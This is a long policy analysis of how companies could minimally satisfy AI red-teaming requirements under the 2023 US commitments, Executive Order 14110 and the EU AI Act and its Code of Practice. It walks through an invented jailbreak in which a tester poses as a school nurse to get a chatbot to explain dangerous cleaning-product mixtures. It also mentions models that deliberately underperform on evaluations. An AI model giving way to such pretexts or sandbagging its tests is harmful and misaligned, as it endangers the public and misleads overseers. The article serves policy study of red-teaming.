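# Checkbox compliance with requirements to red-team AI

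## What a requirement to red-team AI asks for, and what checkbox compliance means

Red teaming is the practice of attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws before others exploit or suffer from them. In AI, the system is usually a chatbot or the large language model underneath it. Testers work mostly by typing prompts to try to get the model to produce something its developer does not want, such as instructions for a weapon or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. AI companies took up the practice before any government asked them to. Since 2023, the United States government, the European Union and several American states have written red teaming, or safety duties close to it, into commitments, orders and laws. These differ a good deal in how much work they require.

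### One test, from prompt to fix

Companies publish few details of their testing, so the following example is invented.

A developer about to release a general-purpose chatbot hires a toxicologist for two weeks. It gives her the chat window that customers will use and a second version of the model without the filter on its answers. Her instructions list things the chatbot must not do, including helping anyone make a poisonous gas at home. When she asks for that help outright, the chatbot refuses. She then poses as a school nurse writing a safety leaflet and asks which cleaning products a family must never mix, and in what amounts the mixture becomes dangerous. The chatbot answers in full. She repeats the nurse's request twenty times in slightly different words and gets a dangerous answer fourteen times.

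She reports the wording, the success rate and how much she thinks the answers would help a poisoner. The developer's engineers train the model on requests like the nurse's, paired with answers that name the products but leave out the amounts, and they tighten the filter. When she tries again, the nurse's story works only once in twenty attempts, but a new story about a crime novelist works half the time, so the engineers go back to work on the model.

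The nurse example relies on a feigned innocent need. Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists this among the usual tactics, along with overwhelming the model with complicated text and slipping malicious code into a request. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, recommends comparing the model with a second, unfiltered version when the aim is to learn how much the model's safeguards contribute.

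The toxicologist is an external red team of one. External red teamers do not work for the developer, though the developer may choose and pay them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) shows that real teams vary widely. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic once had several hundred untrained crowdworkers try to make a chatbot misbehave, and at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models. Salaried staff do much of the work. They know the model well but may know little medicine or law, and their contracts may forbid them to raise concerns in public. Outside experts have more freedom in principle, but some are rewarded with prestige, job prospects or free use of the model, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the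 company. Calling a team "external" therefore doesn't specify who picks the testers, what they may see or whether they may publish.

### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy and probed the others' defenses. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and red teams began breaking into information systems for the systems' owners.

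Its closest counterpart there is the penetration test, in which a client authorizes specialists to break into a network and report how they did it. Such a test has a fairly clear endpoint, because the specialists either reach the customer database or they do not. Chatbot testers have no such target, so somebody must first decide what counts as a failure, and CSET lists what it means to "break" a model among the questions the field has yet to settle. A chatbot's answers also shift with small changes in wording, so the toxicologist in the example measured how the model tends to respond, whereas a penetration tester might have found a specific flaw. A software patch can fix such a flaw for good, while retraining a model makes a bad answer less likely and may not fix its answers to similar requests.

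The terms are also used loosely. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, people from universities, government and companies generally agreed that AI red teaming involves playing the adversary, and agreed that no best practices existed for it. But some people also apply the term to safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker. In the US, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* describes this conception as broader than the usual one in security. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* instead requires "adversarial testing", which means testing a model by trying to make it fail. Elsewhere, the Act gives red teaming as an example of such testing.

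Red teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, so CSET advises people to read the results as a snapshot taken under particular conditions. A report with no findings may mean that the model is robust or that the testers barely tried. Readers can't tell which from the report unless it also covers who tested the model, for how long and with what access.

### The requirements since 2023

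Regulators had a practical reason to take up red teaming, because it is hard to write a numerical safety standard for a generative model that can produce an endless variety of text. IAPP explains that with red teaming, a government can instead name the outcomes it fears and have testers look for them.

Some of the resulting texts are mandates, meaning requirements with legal force. Others are voluntary commitments, which carry no penalty of their own. The main dates are these:

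- July 21, 2023: Seven US companies make the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), red teaming among them.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which gives red teaming a place in federal oversight of AI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes that order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
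- August 2, 2025: The EU's duty of adversarial testing begins to apply to systemic-risk models, the Act's most capable class of general-purpose model.
- January 1, 2026: California's law on the most advanced models takes effect, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).
- June 2, 2026: President Trump signs the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which plans voluntary early government access to some models and authorizes no mandatory licensing.
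- August 2, 2026: Enforcement of the EU duties begins, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
- January 1, 2027: New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and so is Illinois's SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
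- January 1, 2028: Illinois's duty to undergo independent audits is due to begin, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These entries differ in legal force. Some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story published by PBS. The EU duty was mandatory from the start, but for its first year the Commission could not investigate a breach, order a correction or impose a fine, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now do all three, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to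 Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Four things a rule can demand

Whatever its legal force, a rule about red teaming can demand any of four things:

- that testing takes place
- that the testers do it well
- that the results reach someone outside the company
- that the company acts on the findings

A rule can contain one of these without the others, and they differ in how easily an outsider can check them.

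That testing took place is the easiest to show. A dated record is enough.

The quality of red teaming is much harder to regulate. It depends on the testers' expertise, the hours they spend, the access they have, the range of attacks they try, and whether they test the model that the public will actually use. A rule can refer to all this in general terms, as the EU Act does when it calls for protocols that reflect "the state of the art". But a regulator needs standards to compare the work against, and the field has few. CSET would like testers to be able to show that one system has had better red teaming than another, but treats this as a goal not yet reached.

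Disclosure raises the questions of who receives the results and how much they receive. A company can tell the public that a test happened, publish a summary of what it found, or give the full record to a regulator under a duty of confidence. Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a successful attack can help other attackers. Gillespie and colleagues recount that the 2023 executive order required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the federal government.

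Red teaming measures a model's security but does nothing to improve it, as CSET states bluntly. Safety improves when the company acts on the results by retraining the model, adding a safeguard, or postponing or cancelling the release. The main texts differ on whether they require such action. The White House commitments of July 2023 cover testing and publishing the results but include no promise to fix what the testers find, whereas the EU Act requires both testing and mitigation of the risks.

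Now suppose the developer in the invented example faced a rule that required only testing. Two engineers from the product team spend an afternoon testing the chatbot. They take 200 prompts from a list that has circulated online for two years, most of them blunt requests that any current chatbot refuses. They run the prompts on a version of the model that the company will retrain twice before release. The chatbot refuses 194. The engineers file the results with a one-page memo saying they completed adversarial testing. Nobody outside the company reads the memo. The company adds the six failures to a list of known issues and keeps the same release date.

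This developer's engineers made a structured effort to find flaws in its chatbot, and found six. But the testing was poor, because they had no expertise in poisons, tried no disguises and worked on the wrong version of the model. The developer showed the results to no outsider and changed nothing in response, so a customer posing as a school nurse would still get her answer.

### Checkbox compliance

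Checkbox compliance means doing only what is needed to show that a requirement was met, whether or not that serves the requirement's purpose. The engineers' Thursday afternoon of testing is an example. They may sincerely believe they did the job, because the rule described the job as testing and they tested.

A company can go far beyond the requirement and still test poorly if it spends months in earnest on the wrong dangers, while one that does the bare minimum may test rather well if the minimum is high. If the rule had required the developer to hire a qualified outsider, give her the release version, send her report to a regulator and answer each finding in writing, the easiest way to comply would have been much like the toxicologist's two weeks. The damage from checkbox compliance therefore depends on how much the work needed to prove compliance differs from the work that would make the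 model safer, and the drafters of a rule have some control over that difference.

Checkbox compliance differs from both lying and open refusal. If the engineers had made up the spreadsheet without running the prompts, or had deleted the six failures before filing it, the company's record would be false, and anyone who discovered this could prove it. In open refusal, a company declines to sign a commitment, or announces that it will not carry out a test the law requires, and accepts the consequences. A regulator or a journalist can point to the false record or the refusal. A company that has practiced checkbox compliance can hand over its complete file, and every statement in it will be true.

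Checkbox compliance is harder to distinguish from lying once a company advertises its red-teaming. CSET observes that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe. A company that relies on this misunderstanding can mislead the public without saying anything false.

Penalties affect which of these courses a company chooses. A company that declines to sign a voluntary commitment loses some goodwill at most. Under a mandate backed by a fine of 3 percent of turnover, open refusal becomes expensive and lying becomes risky, so a company that would rather not test is left with checkbox compliance. Not every company wants to avoid testing. Gillespie and colleagues point to strong commercial reasons for testing properly, since business customers want chatbots that do not invent facts and tools that behave consistently. The minimum a text allows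 therefore does not reliably predict what a given developer will do, but it determines what a regulator can insist on when the developer has no sufficient reason of its own to test properly.

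## The least that would satisfy the 2023 White House commitments and executive order

Both the White House commitments of July 2023 and Executive Order 14110, which followed in October, left room for a developer to do very little red-teaming. The companies that signed the commitments promised to red-team their models, but the White House appointed nobody to check and set no penalty for breaking the promise. The order gave the Commerce Department legal power to collect test results but did not clearly oblige any company to run a test.

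### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed first: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of their eight commitments is to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". They also undertook to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. Under the White House text, the regime must give "significant attention" to five subjects:

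- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Under a separate commitment, the company publishes a report on its safety evaluations for each significant new release within scope. The report includes the results of the adversarial testing that the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. The company may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if it decides that publishing them would be irresponsible.

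A developer breaks these promises if only its own staff test the model, or if it publishes nothing about the results. The text sets few other measurable requirements, and no minimum number of testers or hours. It doesn't specify what access testers must have, so a developer could limit outsiders to the public chat window and never let them test the model without its filter. The testing regime must draw on "independent domain experts", but the text doesn't define independence, so the developer can choose and pay them.

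The numbered commitment on red teaming also doesn't require companies to test before release. The White House announcement did describe the companies as committing to test their systems "before their release", a phrase repeated in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The reporting commitment implies that some testing comes first, since it refers to tests of fitness for deployment, but a company could do the rest after launch without contradicting the text.

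Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and found an average score of 52 percent. The commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers wrote 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of which concern red teaming (internal testing, external testing and coverage of the listed risks). Tim Fist of CNAS had raised this problem within days of the signing. He applauded the commitments but wanted companies to have some means of proving that they had met them adequately, because doing something on paper can differ greatly from doing it well enough to reduce a risk.

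### Which releases the commitments left out

A scope clause further narrowed the July 2023 commitments. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. The commitments therefore excluded the leading chatbots already in use, and Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they would cover only the next generation. Fist pointed out that they would also exclude a new model that only equaled GPT-4, and probably systems built for a narrow purpose.

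The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and more models will exceed it as the technology improves. If the frontier moves with each release, the commitment covers only models that are better than every rival, so a company whose models are always second-best would never have to test them. The list of named models supports the first reading, while the phrase "industry frontier" seems closer to the second.

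In September 2023 eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Apple joined them in July 2024. The revised clause compares a new model with the most advanced one the signatory itself has produced. This fixed a flaw in the July 2023 version, which a company well behind GPT-4 could have signed without bringing any of its planned models into scope. The table below applies both versions, taking "current" to mean current at the time of release.

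| Release | July 2023 wording | September 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on the market | Outside | Outside |
| A new model more powerful than any other company's or the developer's own | Covered | Covered |
| A trailing company's new best model, still weaker than the leaders' | Outside | Covered |
| A cheaper, weaker version of a company's best model | Outside | Outside |
| An update that changes a model's behavior without making it more powerful | Outside | Outside |

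The last two rows involve models that the public would use. In the toxicologist's case, an update could undo the repair and let the school nurse's request through again, but neither version of the commitments would require new testing because the update wouldn't make the model more powerful. The September wording also created a small loophole. It refers to the best model a company has "produced" rather than released, so a company with a stronger unreleased model could release a weaker one outside the commitments.

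The September text also requires companies to attend to the five listed subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for an image generator, whose maker has little reason to test whether it can copy itself, but each company decides what is relevant to its own model. Wang and colleagues treat the September clause as changing the commitments' scope, though neither text settles whether it bound the seven original signatories.

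The July commitments focused on the most powerful models, which Fist considered an important category to regulate. He noted that the seven signatories included most of the companies able to build them. Far more companies can build narrow systems, and he thought it nearly impossible to get voluntary commitments from all of them. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien also called the explicit focus on frontier models notable.

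### Testing and reporting under the executive order

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws. The rest of the definition describes usual practice but does not require it. Testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" perform it. Two engineers running stock prompts for an afternoon would therefore qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy concluded that the definition does not necessarily require adversarial attacks and arguably includes automated scanning and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

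The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Adding a filter did not exempt a model. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

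The general threshold was high. Experts told Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order* (2023) that it would exclude nearly all the AI services then available. O'Reilly's *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI* argued that the order would have no impact on ChatGPT, Google's Bard or other services of the time. Almost a year later, in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department still put the threshold above "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the order's thresholds for models and computing clusters. However, the order also required companies to report plans to train a model above the threshold, so the government could learn of the model before it existed.

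President Biden's legal authority for the order came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to hand over information needed to assess whether American industry can support national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to use that power within 90 days. Covered companies would report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), and the results of red teaming, along with any steps taken in response.

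The clause on red teaming has two stages. Once the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had issued guidance, companies were to report how their models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on it. Before then, they were to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use
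- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- self-replication or propagation

The first-stage wording fairly clearly requires a company to report only the tests it has run, so a company that has run none has no results to report. The later stage is more open to argument, because requiring results "based on guidance developed by NIST" seems to imply that every covered company would run NIST's kind of test. Even there, the duty is to provide information. Nothing in the clause requires a company to test, sets a standard a model must pass, or forbids the release of a model that does badly.

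A company might have had a slight incentive to test less, because each new test on the four subjects could produce a finding that it would have to explain to the government. The strength of this incentive is hard to judge. Reports to the Commerce Department were confidential, and companies had commercial reasons to look for flaws anyway.

The administration publicly promised more than the clause required. According to the White House fact sheet, reproduced in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), companies "must share the results of all red-team safety tests", and the measures would ensure that systems were safe before companies made them public. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak (*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024) that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release and that companies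 "need to meet that bar". The order set no such bar. Axios observed that it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do about test results it disliked.

### How far the guidance and the reporting rule got

The Commerce Department moved quickly at first, sending out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that the department had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, so the order did produce some compulsory reporting. Boak reported that week that companies had no common standard for their tests. Because the survey answers are confidential, outsiders cannot judge how much testing they were based on.

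NIST's guidance was due by late July 2024. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, published a first draft that month and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on January 15, 2025. The second draft covers much of what the commitments lack. It recommends that developers choose testers who are expert, independent and free of conflicting incentives. Developers should compare the team's time and resources with those of a real attacker and make up for any shortfall, for instance by giving the team extra access. They should also consider waiving legal liability and testing the model with and without its safeguards. For each exercise, they should record the team's composition, expertise, access and time, and include the testers' own view of the outcome.

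By this standard, the engineers' afternoon of testing would look very poor. But the guidelines were voluntary, and developers could meet the objectives in whatever way they considered appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The guidelines were also unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the public had until March 15 to comment. The first-stage wording about tests "the company has conducted" therefore seems to have applied for as long as the order was in force.

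The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned within six months. The department would then have sent questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, with shorter deadlines for corrections and follow-up questions. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies.

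This procedure was more serious than a single survey because officials could have pressed a company that gave vague answers. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Yet the proposed rule, like the order, required companies to report but not to test. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, and Trump's freeze on new regulations then paused it, as Robusto explains in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. The duty to submit test results ended the day Trump revoked the order, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

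### A developer that does the least

Suppose the developer whose afternoon of testing recorded six failures has signed the July commitments and is about to release a chatbot roughly as capable as GPT-4. Because the chatbot is not more powerful than the frontier, the developer doesn't have to test it or show anyone results.

If the chatbot does surpass the frontier, the afternoon's work falls short, because no outsider took part and the company published nothing. To fix this at little expense, the developer adds prompts to cover all five subjects and pays a biologist and a security specialist to spend a day using the public chat window. It then publishes two pages for the general public stating that internal and external experts tested the model in all five areas, with a short description of the procedure and the overall refusal rate. It doesn't have to disclose the hours or the prompts, or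 fix the six failures. A critic could fairly object that two days of work is hardly a "detailed" regime, but nobody is responsible for ruling on the objection. Under the September wording, the developer could also drop self-replication and physical equipment if it decided that neither was relevant to its chatbot.

Under the executive order, the developer has nothing to report about the chatbot if training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but must report to the Commerce Department, in confidence, if it took 2 × 10²⁶. Suppose two of the six failures concerned dangerous viruses and the other four concerned household poisons and racist abuse. Before NIST's guidance, the developer had to report its results on the viruses but could leave out the rest, because the clause named biological weapons but not chemical weapons or discrimination. It could also have left out the toxicologist's finding about poisonous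 gas, the most alarming in the example.

If the developer had run no tests on the four subjects, it could have answered "none" without breaching any clause of the order. That answer would have looked bad, and officials might have asked why it had run none. A false answer or a refusal to answer, however, would have breached a legal duty.

A company subject to both the commitments and the order had less room for superficial compliance. If it had kept its promise to red-team a new model, it would have had results on biological and cyber risks, and the Commerce Department could have demanded those results if the model was above the order's computing threshold. This worked only for models covered by both texts, and only if the company kept its promise, which nobody enforced.

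### The defense of the texts as a first step

The Biden White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Paul Scharre of CNAS also considered them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. His colleague Michael Depp said that going beyond voluntary frameworks would take action by Congress.

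The commitments and the order had the advantage of speed. The seven companies made their commitments immediately, whereas a law would have taken much longer, and the Commerce Department sent out its survey within three months of the order. The order's focus on reporting also fits the part of the Defense Production Act that the department invoked, which is a power to gather information. Robusto notes that some Republicans in Congress called even this use a flawed application of the law, so a requirement to test, or to pass a test, might have been harder still to defend. There were also few settled methods to write into a rule in 2023, and the commitments themselves describe red teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

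This defense explains many of the gaps, but it depends on later steps that the Biden administration did not complete. When Trump revoked the order, the guidance was still a draft and the reporting rule was still a proposal. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June 2026 order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. The 2023 commitments did not end with Biden's order, because the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations, so a signatory could argue that European or state law has already released it.

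Haste and immature science also don't explain every omission. Even without a settled science of red teaming, the July 2023 text could have included a request that companies publish who tested a model, for how many hours and with what access. That would have added one sentence, and readers could then have seen when testing had lasted only two days.

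## The least that would satisfy the EU AI Act's adversarial-testing duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to run adversarial tests, which the US executive order never clearly did. But the Act covers this duty in only part of one sentence, and a company could meet its literal wording with modest effort. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which raises the minimum considerably for companies that sign it but often lets them judge what testing is "appropriate".

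### Which developers the duty covers

The adversarial-testing duty applies to every provider that places a systemic-risk model on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the duty applies regardless of where the provider is located. The European Commission says the rules for general-purpose models also apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely on their own.

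The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US order's threshold. The invented developer's chatbot, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been below the US threshold but is well above the European one. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. An alert from the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, can lead to such a designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

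A company whose models are always second-best is therefore still bound by the duty, though it might have avoided the July 2023 commitments. Under the Act as adopted, providers of models that were on the market before the duty began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The words of Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This is the only phrase in the testing duty that sets a standard of quality. It would probably rule out the engineers' afternoon of testing, since a two-year-old list of blunt requests is not state of the art. But the article names no protocol, and its demands for standardized and state-of-the-art testing can conflict. Testers tend to agree on a protocol only after it has been in use for a while, and by then attackers may be using newer methods.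 The toxicologist made up her school nurse as she went along, which was good red teaming but not standardized. A company that would rather run a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can cite the word "standardised" to justify its choice.

The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting" adversarial testing. Taken alone, these words require a test and a record of it, and the engineers' results and memo would supply both. But the word "including" suggests that the test must also meet the state-of-the-art standard, because it makes adversarial testing part of the evaluation to which the standard applies. This counts against a reading that a company might offer, in which the standard applies to evaluation in general and any documented adversarial test will do.

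Annex XI of the Act requires the provider to describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, along with its criteria, metrics and method for identifying the model's limitations. The provider must also describe, "where applicable", the measures it took to conduct internal or external adversarial testing. That qualifier is odd because the testing duty applies to every systemic-risk model. The provider can devise its own evaluation methods instead of using public protocols, and the annex doesn't require it to record the testers' qualifications or hours. It must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on request.

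The last phrase, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", describes a purpose, so a company satisfies it by designing tests to look for such risks, whatever the tests find. The phrase also limits the duty to systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. Help with making a dangerous virus could qualify, but advice on which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas probably would not, because far weaker models can give it. The toxicologist's most alarming finding may therefore fall outside the European duty, as it fell outside the executive order's reporting clause.

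A separate clause of Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which obliges them to act on what their testers find, but it does not specify how much risk may remain.

Mishcon's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, beside the article. According to the recital, developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", a timing the article doesn't specify. They should also conduct adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and this one allows a company's own staff to do the testing. The text of the Act alone therefore doesn't require a developer to let outsiders test its model.

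### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these phrases into something closer to a work plan. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and six colleagues led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which concerns only systemic-risk models. Signatories must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They complete a full assessment before release and accept these conditions for their evaluation teams:

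- **Time:** Teams get enough time to design, run and analyze the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Access:** Teams can test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also see its internal computations and its written-out reasoning.
- **Staff:** Teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate enough expertise.
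- **Effort:** Testers try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, for instance by retraining the model or giving it extra tools. They also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

The engineers' afternoon would meet none of these criteria, and the toxicologist's two weeks would be only half the suggested time. The Code also places the "state of the art" beyond "best practice", which it defines as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as best, so copying a competitor's routine may not be enough.

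Most of these conditions are flexible. The 20 days are an example of a suitable period, so a signatory can defend a shorter test by showing that the time was adequate for the risk and the method. The qualifications are "indicative". The final text also lacks the numerical indicators that appeared in earlier drafts.

The Code lists red teaming only as an example method, alongside question sets and benchmarks. Signatories must do some open-ended testing, and they must test their safeguards against attack, but only to a depth that matches how far they rely on those safeguards. A company that considers its model too weak to help a terrorist, even without safeguards, can therefore justify fairly little red teaming. This is reasonable if its testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, but otherwise the company is using one weak test to justify another.

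A signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the Code, it must define measurable levels of dangerous capability, leave a safety margin, justify its choices, and hold back a model that fails. However, fewer models will fail if the company sets looser criteria.

### The report to the AI Office

Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. The Code requires the report to justify releasing the model and to include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk. It must also describe how testers drew out the model's abilities and what access and resources they had. The report covers much of what the public could not learn under the 2023 commitments, but the public does not receive it. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

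For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's answers, and it must provide more if the office asks. Five samples from the engineers' afternoon of testing would almost certainly show that their prompts were blunt and unimaginative, but would probably miss the failures. With six failures among 200 prompts, the chance that five random samples include any of them is about 14 percent. The office would have to rely on the company's own count of failures or request a much larger sample.

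The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company releases the model. A signatory that the office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

The Code covers later changes to a model better than the White House texts do. Signatories must update the report when a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, including through further training. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. The Code would cover an update that let dangerous requests through again if the danger was systemic and the company recognized the change as material.

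### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the Code goes beyond recital 114 by requiring external evaluation unless one of two exemptions applies. Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified outside evaluators test the model. The outside evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and signatories must give them adequate time, access and information.

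The first is for a model "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The company must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, and must not know of any difference, including in safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially. In the simplest case, a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, and would probably learn little from repeating all of that testing.

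A model can also serve as a reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that the company has enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This is less reassuring, because such a model may never have gone through the Code's process or been tested by outsiders. Leading models have improved so much since then that few new ones could count as equal to a 2025 model, but a company behind the leaders could use its own old chatbot as the reference and skip outside evaluation.

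Light benchmarks are also better at measuring a model's capabilities than how well its safeguards resist attack. Two versions with the same scores may differ greatly in how easily a school nurse's story gets past their safeguards. The condition about safeguards covers only "known" differences, so a company can more easily claim the exemption if it hasn't looked for a difference than if it has looked and found one. The company must still test its safeguards internally, which should limit this problem if it takes this duty seriously.

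If each new model became the reference for the next, a series of minor improvements might also produce a much more dangerous model that no outsider had tested. The Code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, but it is unclear whether a model excused from outside evaluation meets that requirement. The AI Office could argue that it doesn't.

The second exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite an early search, "such as through a public call open for 20 business days". The think tank interface had recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The Code's version is looser because the 20 days are only an example, and the word "appoint" might cover a company that found good evaluators but could not agree with them on terms. A signatory that uses the exemption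 may still release the model, but it must account for the added uncertainty when judging the risk and explain in the Model Report why it met the conditions.

A developer could abuse this by offering poor pay or an awkward schedule and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. That claim is becoming harder to believe, because experts from 19 organizations attended an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Not all of them would be available, qualified to test for every danger, or independent of every developer. But the office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' skills and independence, which would give it a basis for disputing such a claim.

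### What signing changes

Until a harmonized European standard replaces the Code, signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Under the Act, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company that signs therefore does not have to devise its own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate.

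The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only a harmonized standard brings a legal presumption of conformity. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code. It suggested that other providers compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warned them to expect more requests for information.

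Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign, in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on testing. Meta declined to sign.

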